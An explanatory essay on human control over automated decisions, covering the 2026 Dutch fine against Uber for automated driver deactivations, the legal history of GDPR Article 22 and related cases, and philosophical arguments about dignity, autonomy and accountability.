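# Human control over automated decisions as a matter of dignity and autonomy

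## What happens when software decides about a person?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or settles in practice, without a human weighing the case. Banks use software this way to decide who gets a loan, public agencies to decide who receives a benefit, and online platforms to decide who can keep working. People who lose out often complain that the software made a mistake or treats some groups worse than others. Some people object even to accurate and even-handed software. Appealing to human dignity and autonomy, they argue that a machine should not settle something so serious about a human being, because people should control machines and no one should be treated as an object. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives this objection some legal force by restricting significant decisions based solely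 on automated processing. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the objection is sound, and about whether the usual remedies (human review, appeal, explanation) give people any real power over what happens to them.

### The Uber case

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software shut drivers out of its app. The only larger GDPR fine was the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, as Sterling noted in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

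From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer reviews, according to the AP's statement, which Paganini (2026) quotes in *When the Algorithm Fires You*. If the software flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily blocked the driver's account. It did the same for low customer ratings, and the block became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Sterling gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking needless detours to inflate a fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both depend on the driver's intent, which the software could only infer. While blocked, a driver could not take rides or earn money through Uber.

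The case began in France, where drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, which brought a collective complaint to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with a supplement in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, dates it to 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The release says that drivers had no warning and no opportunity to appeal, and calls the practice "dehumanizing algorithmic management". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) counts 171 complainants. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Complaints from the same group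 had already led the AP to fine Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the European Union.

Brahim Ben Ali, the driver who led the movement, described the effects under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in February 2023. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber Files* (2023), he says that Uber had disconnected colleagues without notice or justification when they were already in debt, often for the large saloon cars it had required them to supply. He also says that Uber refused to let him speak for some 300 disconnected drivers, on the ground that its American policy did not provide for negotiating with unions. This is one party's testimony, but the regulator's later findings agree with it about the lack of warning.

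The AP fined Uber for making fully automated decisions with serious consequences, contrary to Article 22, and for telling drivers too little about them, contrary to Article 13, which sets out what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. Newman's *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (2026) reports that this lack of information kept drivers from understanding the decisions and challenging them. Vimal's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (2026) quotes a statement by the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when they have major consequences for someone, and that a human being should have looked at them first.

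Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Vimal that the AP had examined policies Uber discontinued years ago, and that it offers human reviews and a chance to appeal. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. The AP's findings do not contradict that last claim, since it found only temporary automated blocks in the fraud cases. The AP says software permanently closed accounts over low ratings, but Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber adds that few people were affected, with 126 drivers in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and the AP has published no total of its own, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.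 Rijo also calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was still no final court decision, and the appeals could take several years. A court may still reject some of the AP's findings.

### From the record to the message

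The drivers' case shows the steps that most automated decisions go through. First the deployer, the company or public body that uses the software to decide, collects data about each person. LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) lists some of what Uber held: when drivers connected and disconnected, where they were, the routes they took, and comments on their work by customers and the platform. Every later step depends on this record. If a burst water main forced a driver off the direct route and nobody logged it, the software has data about the detour but not the reason for it.

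Next the software turns the features into a score or tests them against a rule. A score is a number computed from recorded features to predict behaviour or rank cases, and an average of customer ratings is one of the simplest. A rule tests for a pattern, such as a driver accepting many trips and completing few. The deployer also sets a cutoff, the point at which a result triggers action. If a platform sets the cutoff at 4.5 stars out of 5, a driver at 4.49 loses the account and a driver at 4.51 keeps it, though the difference may come from one bad-tempered passenger's rating. Wherever the cutoff is, moving it to leave fewer bad drivers on the road means blocking more honest ones.

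The consequence follows, in this case a deactivated account, and then the notice telling the driver. People at Uber exercised judgement in most of these steps when they chose the data, wrote the rules and set the cutoffs. But they made those judgements in advance, about drivers in general, and the AP found that nobody assessed the particular driver before the income stopped.

Deployers can also put a person between the cutoff and the consequence, but how much human control this adds depends on what that person does. In a separate dispute, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software first checked for fraud against dozens of rules and that two members of its operational risk team then took the final decision, under protocols that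 required them to look at other facts as well. The court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers, and their notices did not say what the drivers had done. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions, records the finding that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act". The court accepted that a human had really taken part in the decision about the fourth driver, who had a personal interview before losing the account.

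A decision that a human signs may still be an automated decision if the signature adds nothing. Software only informs the decision when an employee reads the fraud flag as one piece of evidence, asks the driver about the detour, and is free to conclude that the flag is wrong. The two can look identical to the driver, since both end in a message from the company. Deciding what a reviewer must do to add more than a signature is hard for both courts and psychologists.

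### Dignity, autonomy and agency

Dignity is the worth or standing that every person has, and it forbids treating anyone merely as a thing or a means. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave this idea its most famous expression in 1785 with his formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. Kant allows people to make use of one another. A passenger may use a driver to get across town, as long as the passenger also takes into account that the driver has purposes and reasons of his own.

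Dignity can also mean equal standing. The word used to be tied to rank, and a nobleman could demand a hearing where a servant could not. On the modern view everyone holds the nobleman's rank, and it is an affront to treat some people in a way reserved for those who do not count. This idea usually agrees with the Kantian one that people should not be treated as things, but the two can conflict. A firm that let the same software suspend its drivers and its directors would treat them more equally, but a follower of Kant might reply that it now treats everyone as a thing.

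Autonomy is governing one's life by reasons and values one can accept as one's own. Agency is narrower and more practical. It is the power to affect what happens to oneself by acting. People often treat dignity, autonomy and agency as the same thing, and the drivers' case involved harm to all three, since a driver whose account is deactivated without a reason is slighted, has their plans disrupted and is helpless to respond. But each can be harmed without the others, as variations on the case show.

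Software might label a driver a fraudster and suspend his account on his day off. He sends in a receipt and gets the account back before his next shift. He knew what to do and it worked, so his agency is intact, and his working life continues as he planned. But the company has accused him of cheating without anyone there considering his case. If that wrongs him, it does so by harming his dignity.

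Suppose that Uber leaves a city, and that its managers meet the drivers, explain their reasons and give six months' notice. The managers have not slighted anyone, and the drivers have time to decide for themselves what to do next. But the drivers had no agency over the closure, because nothing they could have done would have kept their accounts open.

A person's autonomy can suffer even when she has plenty of agency. Imagine that a platform publishes every rule, discusses the rules politely with its drivers and applies them without error. A driver then knows exactly how to keep her account. She takes every trip the app offers and stays on the recommended road even when she knows a faster one, in case the software treats a detour as fraud. What happens to her depends entirely on what she does, but she works by standards she would never have chosen. Ben Ali's complaint to the Assemblée nationale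 was partly about this loss of autonomy. He said Uber had promised drivers independence, but they found that they could not refuse rides and faced disconnection if they stayed inactive too long.

### Wrong, unfair, or not a machine's to make

A driver who loses an account can object on different grounds. He may say that the decision was wrong because the road was closed and there was no fraud. He may say that it was unfair between groups if, for example, prejudiced passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents and the software relies on those ratings. Or he may say that a machine should not have made the decision, whatever the result. Better data would fix the error, and correcting for biased ratings might fix the unfairness, but neither would meet the third objection, because a machine would still be making the decision.

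A person can also have a complaint about a bad decision that doesn't depend on software. Ben Ali told the inquiry that Uber disconnected him in 2019 over an accusation that he had harassed and threatened its staff, and that the authorities later dropped the case. If he is right, the decision was bad, but his grievance is about what people said of him and would be the same if no software had been involved.

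Someone who says that a human should have looked may object to a machine making the decision at all, or may only mean that a human would have caught the mistake. Verdier's statement can be read either way. The first objection is the subject here. One way to isolate it is to imagine software that never errs and treats all groups alike, and ask whether it would still be wrong to let it end a person's livelihood. The legal violation that the AP found would remain, because it consists of leaving a human out of a decision this serious, whether or not any driver was honest. It is less clear whether a moral wrong would remain. Uber's figure of 126 drivers does not help settle this. The number of drivers affects the amount of harm, and so the size of the fine, but the objection, if sound, holds for a single driver.

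### Whose control?

The term "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. It may lie with the deployer's staff, with the public acting through legislators, regulators and courts, or with the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Verdier's demand that a human being look first would, on its own, give more control to the staff, since an Uber employee could stop a suspension. The driver would benefit if that employee were careful and sympathetic, but would have no more say in the decision than before.

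In the Amsterdam case, the fourth driver's interview gave Uber's staff a real part in the decision and gave the driver a chance to speak. But the driver still lost the account, and the claim under Article 22 failed because of the interview.

Public control can be just as distant from the person concerned. The 2026 fine came four years after the conduct ended, and drivers who want compensation must still pursue it. PersonalData.IO's founder told Sterling that the group is preparing a class action. Even drivers who win in court may wait for a remedy. Two dismissed drivers, from Britain and Portugal, obtained an order against Uber in April 2023. In October, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay them 584,000 euros, as Faragher reported in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (2023).

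The parties' interests sometimes conflict. Uber argued in the four drivers' case that details of its fraud checks were trade secrets and would help people evade the checks. The court rejected this as a reason for telling the three drivers nothing, but the worry has some basis, because a driver who knows exactly what triggers a flag can continue the fraud without being flagged. Representation on a panel also doesn't guarantee much influence to the people affected by its decisions. Ben Ali said that his deputy had joined a panel on disconnecting and reconnecting drivers, on which four members favoured Uber and one spoke for the drivers.

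His own alternative was a drivers' cooperative. He told the Assemblée nationale that its members had voted for a points-based licence and a committee to run it. Drivers who ran out of points would go back into training, and the cooperative would exclude them only for grave incidents such as sexual assault, after a judge had ruled. In February 2023 the cooperative did not yet have a booking platform, so the plan was untested. It would let drivers set the rules they work under. But members who lost a vote would still have to follow the majority's rules, and the majority could vote to let software deduct the points.

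## How did a right to a human decision enter the law?

The rule behind the Uber fine goes back to a French law of 1978. Lawmakers have rewritten it several times since, for reasons that do not all require the same human involvement. To protect dignity, the rule has to make a human part of the decision itself. To give people a chance to object, it can bring in a human afterwards. To ensure accuracy, it may not need a human at all if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do.

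### France, 1978

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link its files on citizens through a single identifying number. The scandal led to the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. The legal scholar Djeffal (2020) points out in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that earlier data protection laws, such as that of the German state of Hesse, had no rule on automated decisions. The French government's bill for the 1978 law would have stopped courts and public authorities from making fully automated decisions. Parliament extended the ban to private companies and made it stricter for courts.

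Article 2 of the final law covered decisions that involve assessing human conduct. Companies and public authorities could not base such a decision solely on automated processing that defined someone's profile or personality, and courts could not base one even partly on such processing. A pension office could still let a computer calculate a pension from years of contributions, because this does not assess anyone's conduct, but an employer could not rely on a computer profile alone to decide which workers were unreliable.

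Senator Jacques Thyraud set out the reasons in a 1977 parliamentary report. French legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States, and they feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They also feared what Thyraud called a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially in decisions that required interpreting the law. Djeffal notes that the scenario still seemed distant to them, and that Thyraud admitted human decisions could be fallible too.

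That admission suggests that accuracy was not the main concern. If humans should judge conduct even though they make mistakes, the reason must be what it means to be judged by a person, or the need for a person who answers for the judgment. The first reason is close to dignity. The second concerns the duties of officials, though the person judged also has an interest in knowing whom to hold responsible. Article 3 dealt separately with objections, giving everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

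### From a ban to a right

In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a directive on personal data, which member states would carry out through their own laws. The Commission borrowed the French rule but placed it among the rights of the individual. It explained that when powerful institutions base decisions solely on someone's "data shadow", this "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes" within those institutions.

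This is a worry about agency. Suppose a job applicant has a two-year gap in her record because she was nursing her father. In an interview she can explain the gap, and the interviewer may change his mind. If software rejects everyone with such a gap, nothing she says will matter, even though her record is accurate.

The Commission gave another reason in its amended proposal of 1992. It wrote that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. That is a good reason to distrust decisions in which an official goes along with the computer's result, but the rule did not clearly cover them. It applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a deployer can say that a decision was not solely automated if an official took part.

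According to Djeffal, the European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary. It added exceptions and a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. Member states reportedly disagreed about whether to have a rule at all.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Member states had to allow two exceptions. A national law could authorise such decisions if it also protected the person's legitimate interests. An organisation could also make them when entering into or carrying out a contract, as long as it either granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards,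 such as a way for the person to put their point of view.

The contract exception shows how far the rule had moved from its French origins. Under Article 15, a bank could let software approve a loan without any further safeguard, and needed one only if the software refused. This makes sense if the aim is to let people contest decisions that hurt them, because an applicant who gets the loan has nothing to contest. It makes less sense as a way to protect dignity, because if software treats people as things by judging their reliability, it does so even when it approves the loan.

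Member states also differed over how the right worked. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, people could write to an organisation to forbid it from making such decisions about them, or ask it to reconsider one afterwards. If they did neither, the organisation could still make such decisions about them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and in force across the EU since May 2018, replaced the directive. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to close the gap that the 1992 proposal had left. Parliament's text would have barred profiling with significant effects based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise dropped "predominantly".

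Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the head of an EU law, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An automated choice of which advertisement to show someone would usually be too trivial to qualify.

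The article then allows such decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If a deployer relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article leaves the safeguards to that law and does not impose this minimum. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

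Outside the exceptions, a human must therefore take part before the decision takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the software may decide first, and a human has to step in only if the person asks. A loan applicant who consents to an automated decision can object to a refusal but has no guarantee that anyone will consider the application beforehand.

Consent is also an awkward exception to a rule about dignity, and the Commission at one point ruled out such an exception while the 1995 directive was being drafted. People can give up a chance to object, but many who believe that dignity forbids treating a person as a thing think that the person's consent cannot make it permissible. The exception fits better with a rule about autonomy, provided that the consent is free. An applicant who needs a loan and finds only lenders that use software to decide has little choice.

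Neither Article 22 nor the recital that explains it mentions dignity. Under the recital, deployers should correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. These measures serve accuracy and fairness, but those aims alone would not explain why software that is accurate and fair still needs one of the three exceptions.

Djeffal considers the article's central requirement to be suitable measures to protect people's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". He reads this as a duty to design the whole system around those interests, with different measures for different systems. In some cases, he argues, independent oversight may protect people better than telling each of them how a decision was made. His reading suits many kinds of software, but it makes the human decision-maker one safeguard among several. Deployers still can't replace human intervention with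 other measures when a decision is based on a contract or consent, because the article lists it among the minimum safeguards for those cases.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right that people had to invoke. If people have to invoke it, a company can ignore the rule and hope that few of them complain. If it is a prohibition, the company breaks the law as soon as it makes an automated decision that no exception covers, and a regulator can act even if nobody asked for a human decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that Article 22 is a prohibition.

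### Dignity in Europe, fairness in the United States

In *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), the American scholar Meg Leta Jones argues that the European rule differs from United States law because lawmakers had different views of what a computer does to a person. European lawmakers saw full automation as a threat to the dignity of the person whose data was processed, so they gave people a right to have a human involved. American lawmakers tended to see computers as fair and objective, and encouraged automation as a way to counter human prejudice.

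American credit law fits her account. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and later extended it to race, age and other characteristics. The Act's regulations favour scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound". Within limits, a lender may count an applicant's age in such a system, but it has less freedom to do so when a loan officer judges the application. Handing the decision to a formula can look like progress if the complaint is that loan officers trust men more than women.

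Other American rules require human checks, though for different reasons. Under a 1988 law on computer matching, a federal agency that finds a discrepancy between databases generally may not cut someone's benefits until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and given them a chance to contest it. The law protects accuracy and the opportunity to object, and it can help a claimant more than the European right does because the check comes before the agency cuts benefits.

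The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a complaint of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

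Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process. He could not test the accuracy of the score because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it described groups of offenders, and that it wrongly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that counting sex made the prediction more accurate. It also found that the judge had weighed other factors and would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

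But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports that contain the scores to warn judges about the scores' weaknesses, including that the method is secret and that studies suggest such programs may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

The French law of 1978 would have barred the judge from basing any part of the sentence on such a profile, whereas Wisconsin required only that the score not determine the outcome. Much of the argument concerned accuracy, as one would expect from Jones's account. But Loomis also demanded an individual sentence and objected to being judged as a member of a statistical group, which resembles the European concern. The court took this objection seriously, saying that a sentence resting decisively on the score would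 raise a constitutional problem. American law has something like the idea of being judged as a person, but Loomis had to find it in sentencing law, which a rejected loan applicant could not have used.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Many decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, declined to say which items it had counted and how heavily. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

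If SCHUFA was right, OQ had no effective remedy. The agency could say that it had made no decision, and the lender might avoid Article 22 because an employee had handled the application. The lender also could not explain a score that it had not calculated. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken much the same view as SCHUFA in 2014, under the national law that implemented Article 15 of the directive, when it held that a score was not itself an automated decision if a human still had to make the final choice.

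The EU Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically, and the result significantly affected the person if the lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. When lenders relied on the score this heavily, producing it was already an automated decision, and SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The Court of Justice left the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

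The judgment partly addresses the Commission's 1992 worry about officials who defer to a computer. A bank employee's signature no longer takes the score outside Article 22 if the score in effect decides the outcome. The court set no threshold for how much influence is enough. A lender that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview may not be drawing strongly on the score.

The court's main concern was to close a gap in legal protection. It said Article 22 protects people against the risks of automated processing, including errors and discrimination. Its ruling makes the organisation that knows how the score works answerable for it, which helps people like OQ to object but does less for their dignity. A SCHUFA employee who rechecks a score has not met the applicant and cannot grant the loan, so OQ could win human intervention at the agency without anyone considering her as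 a borrower.

### Britain reverses the default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended removing Article 22. Ministers consulted on the idea and decided to rewrite the article instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

A British deployer can now make most automated decisions without fitting them into one of the three exceptions, as long as it has a lawful ground for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data. For example, an employer can now use software to reject job applicants without their explicit consent, but needs a special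 justification if the software uses their health records.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which should stop deployers from avoiding the rules by having someone merely sign off on the decision. But ministers can issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects count as significant. This lets them change which decisions are protected without a new act.

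Under these rules a person can object to an automated decision but usually cannot insist that a human make it from the start. For someone who wants a mistake corrected, this may matter little if the review is quick and the reviewer has real power to change the decision, but it may matter a lot if their income stops during the review or they are too ill or busy to request one. People who think a machine should never make the decision get a human review only after the machine has made it.

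### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that deployers may make such decisions only in the three situations the article already allows. It would also count a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

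AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to "move away from this general ban". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise objected to a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Whether the wording makes that shift is debatable, since "only" would still rule out every decision that fits none of the exceptions. The contract clause would probably matter more. At present, a bank whose staff could assess loan applications may struggle to show that it needs software to do so. Under the clause, the availability of staff would no longer count against the bank, and few routine contract decisions would then fail the necessity test. A recital would have deployers choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but it would not have them compare those solutions with a human decision.

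The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. The Council's first draft removed the changes to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their removal. By April, the changes had returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the new draft, describes it as keeping "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The exceptions stay as they are in the GDPR, and the point about contracts moves to a recital. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft dated 21 May, has a similar recital and keeps the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but courts use them to interpret the law, so banks could still gain much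 of what the Commission proposed.

The Council had planned to agree on its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. That month, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The Parliament must also adopt a position before final talks can begin, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies as adopted in 2016.

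### An emerging human right?

Yuval Shany, an Israeli scholar of international law, argues that the right to a human decision is on its way to becoming a universal human right. A human right belongs to everyone, while an ordinary legal right can depend on being someone's customer or living where a legislature has created it. Nobody can lose a human right, and states must protect it, including against companies. In his December 2023 essay *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany says that new human rights usually gain acceptance through moral argument, an analysis of the problem they would solve and broad political support.

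He finds plenty of moral argument in the documents. Lawmakers in different countries have objected that automated decisions can be arbitrary, unaccountable or discriminatory, and that they leave people no part in the process. They have also argued that a system without empathy offends dignity when it replaces human beings with their data shadows. Because these concerns resemble the reasons for established rights such as due process and equality, he thinks the new right would fit among them. The analysis of the problem rests on how quickly AI is spreading and how uncertain its effects are.

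Laws outside the EU also contain versions of the rule. China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation and reject certain decisions made solely by automated means. The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data, which came into force in June 2023, contains a version of the right, as do several American state consumer laws. Djeffal reprints provisions from Morocco, Senegal, Uruguay, Russia and Azerbaijan, among others. Shany also cites weaker evidence from non-binding documents, namely the digital rights charters of Italy, Spain and Portugal and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for human alternatives to automated systems.

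Shany concedes that lawmakers seldom claim the right has broad international political support, though he expects this to change. Events since then have been mixed at best. Britain has made most automated decisions lawful by default, and the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's rule.

People can decline to use a right on one occasion without losing it. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up a trial but still has the right to one if charged again. So the exceptions need not also count against him, even though they let people consent to an automated decision and nobody can lose a human right.

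The laws differ on what the right is, which is a harder problem for Shany's argument. He acknowledges that some ban certain decisions, others let people opt out, and others offer an appeal. Four days after the Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 was a prohibition, he described it as an opt-out. States can agree that people should be able to appeal without agreeing that a human must decide.

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated treaty on personal data, protects an individual from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Read literally, this requires that the person's views be considered, but not that a human consider them. Software that read an applicant's letter and adjusted its decision might satisfy the wording, even if no human had considered the case. Shany counted 31 of the 38 ratifications the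 treaty needed to come into force.

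## Why should people control machines and not the reverse?

People who believe that humans should control machines, and never the reverse, would not be satisfied with an appeal heard only by software. Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, who both knew early computers well, wrote the classic statements of this belief. Of the two, only Weizenbaum thought that some decisions should stay with humans however good the machines became.

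### Two warnings

Wiener was an American mathematician who worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1948 review of Wiener's first book on cybernetics in *Le Monde*, a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect data on markets and the average person's psychology, predict how people would behave and work out the state's best move. A state with one could beat all the other players by offering them a choice between ruin and planned cooperation.

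Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, took the warning seriously, but he was more afraid that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use the machine to control everyone else. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, a judgement about the computers of his day that no longer holds. In the first edition he criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and he called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings".

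Part of his objection to such organisations was practical, and it gives a reason to let people answer back that does not depend on their dignity. In the control rooms of the Panama Canal, the lock master sends orders and receives signals showing whether the gates and locomotives have responded as ordered. Without those signals he might send a battleship into a closed gate. Officials who only send orders down make the same kind of mistake, because they never learn what their subordinates know.

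Wiener also warned against letting machines decide how people should act. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn might not decide as people would have, or in a way they can accept. He therefore wanted people to examine how a machine works and make sure its principles are acceptable before relying on it. He wrote that people who hand their responsibility to a machine will still bear it, with destructive consequences.

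In the 1960s, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed by how seriously they took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in *Judging Computation*). He thought that even their correct decisions would rest on a basis that no human being should accept. The summary in SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains his distinction between deciding, a calculation that a programmer can automate, and choosing, which takes judgment.

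The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book harshly and saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He denied having set any limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that it would learn about the world through experiences unlike ours, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns. He also feared that computer therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects.

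### The argument in steps

Neither man laid out a formal argument, but much of what they wrote supports this one:

1. Power over a person is acceptable only if whoever holds it must answer to that person.
2. A machine cannot answer to anyone.
3. So a machine should not hold power over a person.

Answering to someone means giving them reasons, listening to their objections and facing consequences if the reasons are bad. The argument would apply even to perfectly accurate software.

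Premise 1 is too strong. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without answering to the patient at the time. Voters in a secret ballot have power over the minority and need not give anyone their reasons. A lottery for a popular school allocates places without reasons, yet many parents think it fairer than letting the headteacher choose. We accept these kinds of power partly because somebody can be called to account for them. The surgeon may have to justify the operation afterwards, courts can protect the minority's rights, and parents can challenge the officials who set up the lottery. A weaker, more plausible premise is that if a decision can do someone serious harm, that person, or someone acting for them, must be able to call somebody to account for it, though not necessarily whoever made the decision.

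Premise 2 was plainly true in 1976. Today a chatbot can give reasons for refusing a loan, consider an objection and reverse the refusal, though the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. But it cannot face consequences as a person can. The applicant cannot sue it, and if a court awards damages, the bank pays. Retraining the software after every successful complaint would correct it but would not make it owe the applicant anything. So the premise is false if answering only means responding to objections, but true if it includes being liable to the person one has wronged.

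With the weaker premise, the conclusion no longer follows. A bank may let software refuse loans as long as the bank is accountable for each refusal. The argument still rules out power that nobody is accountable for, but it allows many automated decisions.

Weizenbaum wanted to rule out more than that, so he needed a further reason. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his claim that computers had strengthened older pressures on people to form an "ever more mechanistic image" of themselves. If he was right, even a decision that someone answers for could do harm by leading people to think of themselves as machines. But this claim about how computers affect a culture needs evidence.

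Later philosophers have given different reasons why power should be accountable to the people under it, and those reasons support different prohibitions.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defends an old idea of freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may spend every day as he likes, but he is not free, because he can do so only while the master allows it. He has to watch the master's mood and stay in favour. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if they have the power to make it serve their interests.

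On this view, a driver can have a complaint before the software has blocked anyone. If the platform can close her account whenever it likes, she depends on its goodwill even on days when she earns well.

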